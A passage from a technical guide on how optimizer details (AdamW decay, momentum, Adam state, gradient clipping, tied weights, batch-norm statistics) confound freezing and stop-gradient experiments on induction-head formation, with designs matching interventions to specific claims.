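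With a zero gradient, PyTorch's AdamW multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 0.9999, so after 10,000 steps the weight is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of its starting value. In *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, Wang and Aitchison (2024) show that a weight trained with AdamW is a running average of its recent updates, scaled up by 1/λ, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 10,000 here. When all new updates are zero, the old ones count for less and less in the average, and the weight shrinks. If the learning rate follows a schedule, the total shrinkage depends on the sum of the rates, so an average rate of 0.0005 over the same 10,000 steps would leave the weight at about 0.61 of its starting value.

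Adam with an L2 penalty shrinks the weight ten times as fast at first. The penalty supplies the only gradient, 0.1, and Adam normalizes it to a full step of 0.001. Since Adam cancels constant factors in the gradient, a decay of 0.001 would produce almost the same steps as a decay of 0.1.

In ordinary training the loss gradient limits this effect. If the gradient varies around zero with a typical size of 10, Adam divides the penalty by about 10 as well, and the average pull is 0.00001 per step, a tenth of AdamW's. Blocking the loss gradient removes this limit. As the old squared gradients fade from Adam's average over several thousand steps, the pull on the component grows, even though the decay setting is unchanged.

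Shrinkage on this scale can disable an attention head. Suppose a head's scores for two positions are 5 and 0, which puts 99% of its attention on the first. After 10,000 steps of AdamW with zero gradients, its query and key matrices have both shrunk to 0.37 of their original size. If the head's inputs stay the same and it has no biases, the score of 5 falls to about 0.68 and the attention on the first position to 66%. The value and output matrices have shrunk too, so the head's output for a given attention pattern is only about a seventh as large. An experimenter who believed this head was frozen might conclude that a fixed previous-token head isn't enough for an induction head to form, when weight decay had in fact disabled the head.

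### Learning rate zero in the two forms of AdamW

PyTorch's AdamW doesn't change a component's weights when that component's learning rate is zero, because it multiplies the decay by the learning rate too. In the paper's version, setting α to zero stops the gradient steps but not the decay, while setting η_t to zero stops both. If a methods section reports only a zero learning rate, readers can't tell which of these cases applies.

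The same decay value also has a different effect in each form. In the paper's form, a decay of 0.1 removes a tenth of the weight per step, so the example needs a decay of 0.0001 to match PyTorch. *Fully Decoupled Weight Decay*, from the documentation of another optimizer library, optimi, similarly converts PyTorch's default of 0.01, at a learning rate of 0.001, to 0.00001.

Programs that implement the paper's form usually have no separate α and η_t. They take a single learning rate and calculate the multiplier by dividing it by a reference rate, which causes trouble if the reference is zero. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* (2022) uses the component's initial rate as the reference and sets the multiplier to 1 if that rate was zero. A component that starts with a learning rate of zero therefore decays at full strength, while a component whose rate falls to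 zero later stops decaying. (MosaicML's AdamW also skips any weight whose `requires_grad` setting is off, which PyTorch's doesn't.)

*How to jointly tune learning rate and weight decay for AdamW* (Schaipp, 2024) gives another version, which divides by the rate set when the optimizer is created. If that rate is positive and only the component's own rate is zero, the component doesn't decay. If the optimizer is created with a rate of zero, the program stops with an error. The same formula has three outcomes at a learning rate of zero, depending on the code.

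Schaipp used this version in a linear regression with 1,000 weights and artificial data to test how much the difference between the two forms matters for choosing settings. Over a grid of learning rates and decays, the best decay depended on the learning rate in PyTorch's form but hardly at all in the paper's. Schaipp recommends halving the decay in PyTorch whenever the learning rate doubles, which keeps their product constant. The regression is a very simple problem, but Schaipp reports that the rule also worked well for a vision transformer.

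The coupling complicates experiments that slow a component down. Cutting its learning rate to a tenth in PyTorch's AdamW also cuts its decay to a tenth. Raising the decay setting tenfold restores the original shrinkage per step, but the shrinkage is then ten times as strong relative to the gradient steps, and the component may settle at smaller weights. Both choices therefore change more than the speed of learning. The difference may be negligible when the decay is small and the run is short, and a run without weight decay on the component would show whether it is.

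### Leftover momentum

Momentum can move a weight after its gradient has dropped to zero even if there is no weight decay. Suppose that the gradient has been steady at g for a long time, so that Adam's running average m equals g and every step has size η. After n steps with a zero gradient, the average has fallen to

m = 0.9ⁿ · g

The average of squared gradients changes much more slowly, so the step sizes are close to 0.9η, 0.81η, 0.73η and so on. The total is

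η · (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 9η

The weight therefore moves about nine ordinary steps further, mostly within the first twenty updates. At a learning rate of 0.001, this is a distance of 0.009, which AdamW's decay takes 90 steps to cover in the example above. With β₂ = 0.95, the denominator shrinks faster and the total rises to about twelve steps. If the gradient mostly changes sign from batch to batch, the average is closer to zero and the weight moves less.

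Nine steps rarely matter in a run of many thousands. They matter more if the experimenter freezes a component at a precise moment, such as just before a sudden fall in the loss, or compares checkpoints a few steps apart. The problem is more serious with Lion, because it steps by the sign of a running average, and that sign stays the same while the average decays towards zero. Lion can therefore keep moving the weight by full steps for thousands of updates after a steady gradient disappears.

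When a mask applies to only some of the data, however, momentum can still move a weight during a masked batch. This movement is the delayed effect of earlier batches that the experimenter allowed the weight to learn from, and the masked batch doesn't contribute to it.

At a learning rate of zero, PyTorch's optimizers take no leftover steps, because they multiply the momentum by the current rate. Some other programs multiply the gradient by the rate before adding it to the momentum. The code of PyTorch gives the formula that they use,

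velocity ← μ · velocity + η · g

w ← w − velocity

where μ is the momentum setting. Loshchilov and Hutter's version of SGD also has the rate inside the momentum. When η drops to zero in this form, the velocity still contains earlier steps, and with μ = 0.9 the weight again travels about nine steps further.

### Releasing the component

An experimenter may hold a component still for part of the run and then let it learn again, for example to test whether a circuit can form late. The component's first updates after release depend on what the optimizer did in the meantime. Besides the two running averages, Adam keeps a step counter for each weight or weight matrix, which determines how strongly it corrects the averages. PyTorch creates all three when a weight first has a gradient and updates them only in steps where it has one, regardless of the learning rate.

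The table shows the result for β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, with a steady gradient after the release.

| How the component was held | Adam's averages and counter at release | Steps after release |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate zero | Up to date | Normal |
| Gradient zero for 10,000 steps | Averages almost zero, counter high | Up to about 6.6 times normal size |
| Gradient absent, after earlier training | Unchanged since the freeze | Influenced by old gradients |
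| Gradient absent from the start, or weight newly added to the optimizer | Empty | Normal size, but direction set by the first few batches |

The case in the second row is the most dangerous. Long after the gradient has gone, both of Adam's averages are near zero, and because the step counter is high, Adam applies almost no bias correction. When the gradient returns, Adam's denominator grows more slowly than its numerator, so the steps are again oversized, as they are after an experimenter restores a scaled-down gradient.

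Old averages can also push the component in the wrong direction. Suppose the gradient was steadily 1 before the freeze and is −1 after the release. The average after n steps is 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1, which stays positive for six steps, so the weight moves about 2.4 ordinary steps the wrong way before reversing. A sign change like this occurs in the three-weight network, where the gradient of c changes sign while c is frozen because the upstream weight a crosses zero.

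When Adam's running averages are empty, its first step has size η, however noisy the gradient is. Once the averages have settled, a weight whose gradient is mostly noise takes steps of about 0.23η. The early steps of a released component can therefore be about four times as large as those of a similar component that was never frozen.

Some users in Doyup's thread suggest creating a new optimizer that leaves out the frozen weights. This stops them from moving, but it also resets the averages of every other weight, so the comparison run needs a new optimizer at the same step. If the frozen component is still in the backward pass, its gradients also accumulate, because PyTorch adds each new gradient to the `.grad` field and the optimizer clears only the gradients of the weights it holds. After 1,000 steps with a gradient of 1, the field contains 1,000. If the program clears gradients after each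 optimizer step and the experimenter adds the component to the optimizer just before the next backward pass, the first update uses the whole sum. Setting the field to `None` when the component is released avoids this.

Setting the learning rate to zero is the cleanest way, at least in PyTorch, to hold a component fixed if it will resume training later. This uses more memory and computation than freezing, because the program still calculates the component's parameter gradients and updates the optimizer's running averages. With an L2 penalty, those averages also include the penalty, as in ordinary training.

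### Weights followed by normalization

Some networks normalize the output of a layer, dividing it by its own size or spread before passing it on. Halving all the layer's weights then halves both the output and the number that divides it, and the result stays the same. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, not its length. Convolutional layers followed by batch normalization are the standard example, and some transformers normalize queries and keys in the same way. (A head's output matrix in an ordinary transformer doesn't qualify, because the network adds its output to the rest of the residual stream before normalizing.)

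If the optimizer shrinks such a component while its gradient is zero, the component's output doesn't change, so a researcher who checks only the loss or the activations would find nothing wrong. But the component will learn at a different speed after its release.

Let f be the loss as a function of the weight vector w. Multiplying w by a positive constant s has no effect on the loss, so f(s·w) = f(w). Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives

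∇f(s·w) = ∇f(w) / s

Halving the length of the weights therefore doubles their gradient. A plain gradient step also doubles, which makes it four times as large relative to the shorter weights. Adam cancels the increase in the gradient, so its step keeps the same absolute size and becomes only twice as large relative to the weights. If AdamW has shrunk a component to 0.37 of its original length, a later Adam step is 2.7 times as large relative to the weights, and a plain gradient step would be 7.4 times as large.

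In ordinary training, gradient steps counteract this shrinkage. Changing the length of w does not affect the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w and a plain gradient step makes w slightly longer. Weight decay makes it shorter, and the two effects tend towards a balance. When the gradient is zero, only weight decay acts on w.

Wang and Aitchison prove a related result for networks in which only the direction of the weights matters. Suppose two AdamW runs start from the same random weights, except that one set is scaled by a constant. The runs give the same outputs throughout training if they have the same product of learning rate and decay and the same ratio of initial learning rate to initial weight size (with ε adjusted to match). Halving the initial weights therefore has the same effect as doubling the learning rate and halving the decay. By the same reasoning, a component that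 has shrunk to 0.37 of its length resumes training as if the experimenter had multiplied its learning rate by 2.7 and divided its decay by 2.7.

This comes on top of any oversized steps from Adam's faded averages. After 10,000 steps with zero gradients, the largest steps could be around 6.6 × 2.7, or roughly 18 times their usual size relative to the weights, although the vector would lengthen as it moved and soon reduce the ratio. Holding the component at a learning rate of zero in PyTorch prevents both effects, because its weights keep their length and Adam's averages stay current. (Batch normalization also keeps running statistics of the activations, which can change even then.)

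## Effects on the parameters that were left alone

A component with a learning rate of zero keeps its weights, but its gradient can still affect how the rest of the network trains. This happens through gradient clipping, a common safeguard against sudden large updates. The program treats the gradients of all weights as one long vector and measures its length, the global norm. If the norm exceeds a threshold G, the program shrinks every gradient by the same factor. PyTorch's *clip_grad.py* calculates this factor as

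min(1, G / (norm + 10⁻⁶))

and ignores any weight whose gradient is `None`.

Suppose the clipping threshold is 1, the component's gradient has norm 3 and the gradient of all other weights has norm 4. The global norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so clipping multiplies every gradient by 0.2, and the norm for the other weights falls from 4 to 0.8. If the component is frozen and has no gradient, the global norm is 4, so clipping multiplies the other weights' gradient by 0.25 and its norm falls only to 1.0, which is 25% larger than 0.8.

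| Treatment of the component | Its norm at clipping | Global norm | Gradient of the other weights after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Learning rate zero | 3 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Gradient set to zero after clipping | 3 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Gradient multiplied by 0.1 before clipping | 0.3 | 4.01 | 0.997 |
| Gradient set to zero before clipping | 0 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Frozen, gradient absent | none | 4 | 1.0 |

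The difference can be much larger. In the first step of the three-weight network, the gradients of −2, 16 and 4 have a global norm of 16.6. Freezing c, whose gradient is 16, reduces the norm to 4.5. With a clipping threshold of 1, the gradients of a and b after clipping are therefore 3.7 times as large as in ordinary training.

With a zero learning rate, the clipping factor exactly matches that of an ordinary run only on the first step. In the three-weight network, the error shrinks much more slowly when c can't move, so c may keep receiving large gradients that an ordinary run would have eliminated. If so, the other weights get smaller gradients after clipping than they would in the ordinary run.

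### Clipping under Adam

Adam cancels a constant clipping factor, just as it does with gradient scaling, so its steps are practically the same whether the factor is 0.2 or 0.25.

If the experimenter freezes the component partway through, the factor changes from 0.2 to 0.25 while Adam's averages still include the smaller gradients from before the freeze. With a steady gradient and the usual settings (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999), the other weights' steps grow by up to 23% and are still about 7% larger after 1,000 steps.

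In a real run the norm differs from batch to batch, so clipping also changes how much each batch counts. Suppose that half the batches contain many repeated sequences, and that an induction head's gradient has a norm of 20 on those batches and 3 on the others. The gradient of all other weights has a norm of 4 on both. One of those weights has a gradient of 1 on ordinary batches and −2 on repetitive ones:

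| | Ordinary batch | Repetitive batch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Clipping, head in training or at learning rate zero | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.051 |
| Clipping, head frozen and its gradient absent | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

On average, gradient descent lowers this weight when the norm includes the head's gradient and raises it when the head is frozen. Adam doesn't remove this effect, because it averages gradients across batches after clipping has changed their relative sizes. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) similarly notes that one block with large gradients can dominate the global norm, and that the effect on AdamW depends on the history of both its running averages.

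*After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured this side effect in networks that control agents in cooperative games. The networks have shared layers that feed a policy head, which chooses actions, and a value head, which predicts future reward. In one version, the researchers placed a stop-gradient between the shared layers and the value head. They also multiplied all rewards by a constant, which keeps the best strategy the same but changes the size of the value head's errors.

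| Rewards multiplied by | Gradient from the value head to the shared layers | Clipping factor | Policy gradient at the shared layers after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.364 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.0072 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.0015 |

Before clipping, the policy gradient was about 0.15 in every row. The stop-gradient worked as intended, but the value head reduced the shared layers' clipped gradient by a factor of about 37 between the first row and the last. Without a value head, the clipping factor was 1.

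The agents' behaviour also depended on the reward scale. In one game, networks with a stop-gradient were trained with clipped Adam, and their average return (in unscaled rewards) fell from 7.39 at the smallest scale to 5.57 at the largest. The average return of networks without a value head stayed at about 4.8. Clipping may not explain the whole decline, because the policy update also uses the value head's predictions.

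The effect of clipping depends on how often it happens. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a language model training run, clipping at a threshold of 1 affected only 0.16% of steps after the initial phase. In *TACD* (2026), which trains models to generate human motion from text, clipping at the same threshold was active at nearly every logged update.

OPEN-1B also skipped five optimizer steps whenever the total gradient norm exceeded 5. This happened twice, and the smaller of the two norms was 5.78. Freezing a component with a gradient norm above about 2.9 would have removed it from the total and kept that norm below 5, so the whole model would have taken the five steps it skipped.

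Clipping each weight separately avoids the problem. *Training nGPT* (2026) describes a method that limits a weight's gradient using only that weight's own history. The comparison run has to use the same clipping method. Alternatively, an experimenter can keep global clipping, record the clipping factors from the ordinary run, and apply them in the run with the intervention.

### Tied weights

Freezing the embeddings also freezes the output layer if the two share one table, as in Bogoychev's translation models, because PyTorch treats the table as a single parameter with one `.grad` field. Freezing the output layer may therefore have caused some of the quality loss he saw when he froze the embeddings.

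A stop-gradient at the embedding layer's output doesn't separate the two roles either. Take a network that uses the same weight e at the input and the output:

y = e · w · e · x

With e = w = x = 1 and a target of 3, the error is −2 and each use of e contributes −2 to its gradient. Stopping the gradient after the first use removes one contribution, but the other contribution still raises e, which also changes the input side.

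To freeze only the input role, the experimenter has to store two copies of the table and freeze the one used for input. The comparison run also needs two copies, both trained. Otherwise the experiment mixes the effect of freezing with the effect of separating the tables.

### Normalization statistics

Some parts of a network change without any gradient. Batch normalization, common in image models, rescales activations using the mean and spread of the current batch. It also updates running averages of both during every forward pass in training mode, and uses these averages when the model is evaluated. With PyTorch's default setting, the update is

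running mean ← 0.9 · running mean + 0.1 · batch mean

The learning rate doesn't appear in this formula, so the running mean changes even if every learning rate is zero. If it starts at 0 and the new data have a mean of 2, the running mean reaches about 1.76 after 20 batches.

This probably explains a puzzle in *Model gets worse with learning rate 0*, a thread on the fast.ai forum. A user ran a pretrained model on worse data with a learning rate of zero and no momentum, and the model still got worse. The user suspected the batch normalization layers but had not yet tested this.

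The running averages in a frozen component's normalization layers can also change when upstream weights change its inputs. The component then gives a different output for the same input at evaluation, even though its weights are constant. Switching these layers to evaluation mode keeps the averages fixed, but it also changes training, because the layers then use the running averages instead of each batch's own statistics, and no gradient flows through those averages. The comparison run should therefore use the same mode. Standard transformers don't have this problem because they normalize each token's vector separately and keep no running averages.

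### Competition between circuits

Clipping, tied weights and running averages spread an intervention's effects to other parameters because of how training is implemented. Even without them, an intervention on one circuit can affect another because both reduce the same loss. Once one circuit predicts an example correctly, the gradient from that example is small, so the other circuit learns little from it.

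*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves a version of this for a model that can either memorize which tokens go together or use an induction circuit to look up the pair in the sequence. Let r be the share of queries with rare tokens, which the model can't memorize, and v the share of the remaining queries whose answer differs from the usual one. Once memorization is complete, the induction circuit's average gradient shrinks by a factor of approximately

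r + (1 − r) · v

With r = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the factor is 0.28. Freezing the weights that memorize would therefore leave the induction circuit with a larger gradient, so the circuit might form sooner even though those weights aren't part of it.

The same study's experiment with competing induction circuits used a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. Any two layers can form the circuit, so there are three possibilities:

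| Layers | Attending to the previous token | Matching | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | α | β | γ |
| 1 and 3 | α | β′ | γ′ |
| 2 and 3 | α′ | β″ | γ′ |

The researchers trained several thousand models, giving β and β″ random starting values between 0 and 0.6 and setting the other five parameters to zero. A large β″ tended to favour the circuit across layers 2 and 3, which contains β″. The parameters that seemed to matter to a circuit they were not part of were β for the circuit across layers 1 and 3, and β″ for the circuit across layers 1 and 2. The circuit across layers 1 and 2 also seemed to need a large β, which is one of its own parameters.

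According to the researchers, the first two circuits in the table cooperate because they share α, while the third competes with both for the same layers. For example, the single head in layer 2 would have to attend to the previous token in the third circuit but find a match in the first. A large β″ might help the first circuit indirectly, by strengthening the third enough to hold back the second. The boundaries between winning circuits were sharp wherever the third circuit was involved, which fits this explanation.

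If a researcher froze β at zero and the circuit across layers 1 and 3 failed to form, that would not show that β belongs to the circuit, because freezing β could have helped a competing circuit. The study varied starting values rather than freezing anything, and it restricted training to the seven parameters by projecting the weights back onto them after every step. Holding β′ at zero, which removes the circuit across layers 1 and 3, would test the study's explanation. If the explanation is right, the circuit across layers 1 and 2 should then no longer need a large β″.

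In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) intervened directly on a competing circuit. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model can memorize the chains and work out which one produced a sequence, or it can use an induction head to estimate the transitions from the sequence. With fewer than about 94 chains, the models memorized them without first developing an induction head. With more, they developed an induction head, though many eventually memorized the chains too.

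The researchers then multiplied the gradient at the first layer's attention to the previous state by 0.1, leaving the forward pass unchanged. The number of chains needed for an induction head roughly doubled, even though they allowed ten times as many training steps. With 150 chains, an ordinary model would be expected to develop an induction head, and one with the reduced gradient to memorize the chains instead. The induction head still forms when there are more chains, but the reduced gradient delays it, which gives the model time to memorize a smaller set first.

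Two checks support this interpretation. Under plain gradient descent, the reduced gradient delayed the induction head when there were many chains but did not affect memorization when there were few chains. Speeding up memorization, by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that produced each sequence, raised the threshold about tenfold. Both shifts were estimated from only four seeds, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

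An intervention can therefore change the outcome by altering the competition between circuits as well as by removing something a circuit needs. It can also leave the loss unchanged because another component takes over, as the redundant induction heads in the Omniglot networks could. Measuring the strength of every plausible circuit throughout training helps tell these cases apart. If a competing circuit grows just before the expected one stops developing, the researcher can repeat the run with the competing circuit blocked.

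### What to log

| Quantity | How to record it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change | Distance of the component's weights from their values at the start of the intervention | Weight decay or leftover momentum in a supposedly frozen component |
| Update size | Length of each optimizer step, separately for the component and the other weights | Gradient scaling that Adam has cancelled, or oversized steps after release |
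| Upstream gradient | Two backward passes on the same weights and batch, with and without the intervention | A stop-gradient in the wrong place |
| Clipping factor | Global norm before clipping, and the component's own norm | A change in the gradients of the other weights |
| Optimizer state | Adam's averages and step counters at the start and end of the intervention | Outdated, faded or empty averages |
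| Seeds | Starting weights, data order and outcome of every run | Differences due to chance |

The two backward passes have to start from identical weights, because after even one update the gradients also differ for other reasons. Hao and colleagues made this comparison with the code that ran their training updates. A separate test script could have missed an error in the training program. The clipping factor is easy to log, since PyTorch's clipping function returns the global norm from before clipping.

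Each intervention run needs a control run with the same seed, since small differences at the start can determine which solution the network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves this for networks that learn modular addition by representing numbers as waves. If all frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one whose starting phases are best aligned comes to dominate.

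One matched pair is still not enough. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on 94 chains, some developed an induction head early and others still had none after 50,000 steps. An average formation time would describe neither group, so it is better to report how many runs formed the circuit and when each did. If a circuit forms in half of all runs, an experiment with four seeds has a one in eight chance of getting the same result from all four.

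## Which claims about circuit formation each intervention can test

Saying that a circuit needs a component to form can mean several things. The component's weights may have to change. Or they may not need to change, but the rest of the network depends on what the component computes or on the gradient that passes back through it. One of these claims can be true while the others are false, so a researcher has to match the intervention to the claim. The table lists and names six such claims.

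| Claim | Intervention | Supporting result | Main rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update: the component's weights must change | Freeze it from the start | The circuit forms in ordinary runs but not in frozen ones | The frozen values were unusually bad | Freeze it at several different random values |
| Computation: other parts need what it computes | Clamp its output to zero throughout training | The circuit fails without the output | The clamp also removed the gradient through the component | Keep the output, but hold the weights constant and stop the gradient there |
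| Signal: the gradient through it teaches upstream parts | Stop the gradient at its input while its weights learn | An upstream part fails to form | The stop-gradient also kept the component from learning | Compare its parameter gradients with and without the stop-gradient |
| Speed: its learning speed sets the timing | Train with a series of component learning rates | Formation time changes steadily with the rate | Slower learning let a competing circuit win | Track competing circuits, and repeat the series on another component |
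| Maintenance: continued updates keep the circuit in place | Freeze it once the circuit has formed | The circuit decays only in the frozen run | The circuit was moving to other heads anyway | Continue an ordinary run from the same checkpoint and test every head |
| Order: one part must form before another | Hold the earlier part at a learning rate of zero and release it at different steps | The later part forms later when the release is later | The two parts depend on each other | Hold the later part instead and see whether the earlier one forms on time |

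Every design also needs matched seeds and logs of weight change, clipping and optimizer state. If a component that was meant to be frozen keeps changing, the experiment can't test any of these claims.

### Separating weight updates from the upstream signal

The update and signal claims are easy to confuse because calling `detach` on a component's output both stops the component from learning and blocks the gradient through it. A two-by-two design varies these two effects separately. Here F is the component, h is the residual stream it reads, and sg is stop-gradient.

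| | Gradient passes upstream through F | No gradient passes upstream through F |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of F update | Ordinary training: h + F(h) | Stop-gradient at the input: h + F(sg(h)) |
| Weights of F stay constant | Freezing: h + F(h), with F frozen | Stop-gradient at the output: h + sg(F(h)) |

Suppose that ordinary training always produces the circuit and the researcher records only whether it forms. Each possible requirement then leads to a different pattern of results:

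| What the circuit needs | Ordinary | Frozen | Stop-gradient at input | Stop-gradient at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither updates nor signal | forms | forms | forms | forms |
| Updates only | forms | fails | forms | fails |
| Signal only | forms | forms | fails | fails |
| Both | forms | fails | fails | fails |
| Either one | forms | forms | forms | fails |

A stop-gradient at the output causes a failure in four of the five rows, so comparing that run only with ordinary training can't distinguish the four. Freezing the component tests the update claim, because the signal still passes through, and a stop-gradient at the input tests the signal claim, because the component still learns. The stop-gradient at the output removes both the updates and the signal, and is needed to show whether either one alone would have been enough.

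It can also show that a circuit failed to form because a frozen component sent back a gradient that trained an upstream weight in the wrong direction. In the three-weight network, the upstream weight a ends at about 1.1 in ordinary training, −2.2 with c frozen, 1.2 with the stop-gradient at the component's input and 3.9 with the stop-gradient at its output. Freezing c therefore lowers the final value of a by 3.3 when the gradient passes back to a and raises it by 2.7 when the gradient is blocked. A circuit that required a positive a would fail only in the frozen run. That failure wouldn't show that c has to update, because blocking the gradient would let the circuit form even though c never changed.

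The design doesn't work if the researcher freezes the component at a value that transmits nothing, such as zero, because the frozen run is then identical to the run with the stop-gradient at the output.

A failure with the stop-gradient at the input can also be hard to interpret. If an upstream part does not form, the component receives worse inputs and may fail to learn for that reason alone. The researcher should measure both parts throughout training to see which failed first, because the final result shows only that both did.

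A fifth run tests the computation claim by clamping the component's output to zero. In both this run and the one with the stop-gradient at the output, the component receives no updates and passes no gradient upstream, so the runs differ only in whether its output is present. That output comes from the frozen weights, so if they are random, the comparison shows whether a random computation helps, which may be weak evidence about the computation that training would normally produce.

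Existing studies cover parts of this design. Dong and colleagues froze the queries and keys of every head but let gradients pass through them, while Rofin and colleagues blocked gradients between positions but kept training the weights. The two studies used different tasks and intervened on all heads together, so their results cannot be combined to complete the design.

### Why the speed claim needs component learning rates

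Under Adam, multiplying a component's gradient by 0.1 can't test whether a circuit forms late because that component learns slowly. Adam cancels the constant, so the component still trains at its usual speed and the circuit would form at the same step whether or not the hypothesis was right.

The small model in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* shows the difference. It has three numbers, p, q and r, whose product has to reach 1. Let all three start at 0.1, and count the circuit as formed when the product reaches 0.5. For simplicity, assume that every Adam step is equal in size to the learning rate, 0.001. The factor in the table applies only to r.

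| Factor applied to r | Steps if it scales the gradient | Steps if it scales the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 694 | 694 |
| 0.5 | 694 | 868 |
| 0.1 | 694 | 1,357 |
| 0.01 | 694 | 1,946 |
| 0 | 2,136 | 2,136 |

Gradient scaling has no effect until the factor reaches zero, when it triples the formation time. Changing the component's learning rate has a gradual effect. Adam's steps vary in size in a real run, so the exact counts would differ, but the contrast would remain.

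A series of rates also shows how much the component's speed matters. Halving the rate of r delays formation by only 25%, because p and q keep growing at full speed. Halving all three rates would double the formation time T. One way to express this is the component's sensitivity,

S_c = −∂ln T / ∂ln η_c

where η_c is the component's learning rate. A sensitivity of 1 means that halving the rate doubles T, and a sensitivity of 0 means that the rate has no influence. If multiplying every rate by a constant divides T by that constant, the sensitivities of all components add up to 1. In this example they are 1/3 each, so no single component sets the timing. In a real network the sum would only be approximate, since warm-up schedules, weight decay and Adam's running averages have timescales of their own.

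Moderate factors, such as 0.5 and 2, are the most informative. At a factor of 0.01, p and q grow to about 2.05 while r reaches only 0.12, so the model learns a different solution that barely uses r. The experiment is then more like freezing r than slowing it.

Final loss is a poor proxy for when induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a non-monotonic relation between when the heads emerge and the final validation loss, so earlier heads don't reliably mean a better model. To find out when the heads form, a researcher has to measure them directly at many checkpoints.

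The slower rate should also apply from the first step. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) masked 95% of the training samples in a 100-step window around the emergence of induction heads, and the heads continued to develop. Samples that strongly influenced the heads were also spread evenly over training. The paper infers that formation depends on steady accumulation and not on particular data at the time of the transition. If that is right, slowing a component only during the transition may come too late to change much. Another possible explanation is that the masking did not slow learning by much, because an optimizer such as Adam takes steps of roughly normal size even when few samples remain.

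### Does a finished circuit need further updates?

Few interventions test the maintenance claim, but observations of ordinary training show why it is worth testing. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, some of the early induction heads that faded became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. Removing them no longer affected the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. Other faded heads began attending to earlier copies of the current token, and removing those still did damage. A study of maintenance should therefore use ablations as well as attention scores, to avoid counting useful heads as lost.

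Freezing an induction head just after it forms could have three outcomes. If the head keeps its pattern when frozen but loses it in ordinary training, the head's updates were removing the pattern, which is the opposite of the maintenance claim. If the head loses the pattern only when frozen, its updates were probably adjusting to changes in its inputs. If the pattern survives in both runs, the head doesn't need further updates to keep it, at least for the length of the experiment.

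Freezing everything upstream of the head as well would test the explanation about inputs. The head would then have the same attention pattern for a given text for the rest of the run, so any further loss of the induction ability must come from later layers. The weights must stay constant, because if weight decay shrank the head, the resulting loss would look like evidence for the maintenance claim.

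A circuit's need for weight updates is also distinct from its need for suitable data. A circuit might persist with frozen weights but disappear if its weights keep training on text where copying no longer improves prediction. Testing this would mean switching to such text after the circuit has formed and continuing to train every weight.

### Order and dependence

Two parts of a circuit may appear in the same order in every run without the later one depending on the earlier one. They might simply learn at different speeds. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* offers a case where the mathematics goes further. In its three-parameter model, which learns output, matching and previous-token attention in that order, all three parameters start at zero and their gradients depend on each other:

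- The gradient for output is nonzero from the start, because even untrained attention averages over a context that contains the correct label.
- The gradient for matching contains the output parameter as a factor, so matching can't start until output has.
- The gradient for previous-token attention contains both other parameters as factors, so it needs both of them to have started.

In the paper's model, once output and matching are in place, previous-token attention receives a very strong gradient and emerges quickly. The earlier head's learning signal in effect comes through the later head. This supports both the signal claim and an order claim.

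Holding matching at zero would therefore keep previous-token attention at zero for as long as the hold lasted. This would not show that matching has to be fully formed first, because holding it at a small positive value would let some gradient through, and previous-token attention could begin to grow. The experiment needs at least two holding values to tell whether matching must fully form first or only has to be above zero.

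Researchers have also made claims about the order in which whole abilities develop. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its later predictions. Their main reason was that both appeared abruptly in the same part of training. This may mean that other forms of in-context learning can develop only after this transition.

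Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by changing the loss. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens. In one version, called HAPAX, they left out the loss at every position where copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens would correctly predict the next token. This excluded 31.7% of positions from the loss, but those tokens stayed in the model's context.

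After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and HAPAX with 13.3%. A control model with the same number of positions masked at random reached 93.5%. HAPAX therefore failed to copy because of which positions the researchers masked, not because it had less data to learn from.

They then tested 34 tasks that require an answer not copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples with other countries. HAPAX averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the researchers excluded examples that happened to have the same answer as the question, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. On this stricter test, the two models learned to do the tasks at about the same time.

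This is good evidence that these tasks don't depend on an abrupt transition to strong copying. They may still need some induction heads, since one head in HAPAX gradually developed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 of 128 heads in the ordinary model. The main comparison used one seed, but similar trends appeared in two more seeds run on different hardware and in a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters.

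### One pair of heads under four interventions

A transformer with two attention layers and one head in each can illustrate what can be concluded from each outcome. When trained normally on random tokens that repeat later in the sequence, it develops a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. Because each layer has only one head, no other head can take over. The preceding token also helps predict the next one only through the induction head.

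The predictions in the table are inferences, since the experiments described so far did not compare all four interventions on one pair of heads.

| Intervention | Predicted outcome | What formation would show | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the previous-token head at random values | The circuit fails or works poorly | The head's weights need not change from these values | These values are not enough in this network |
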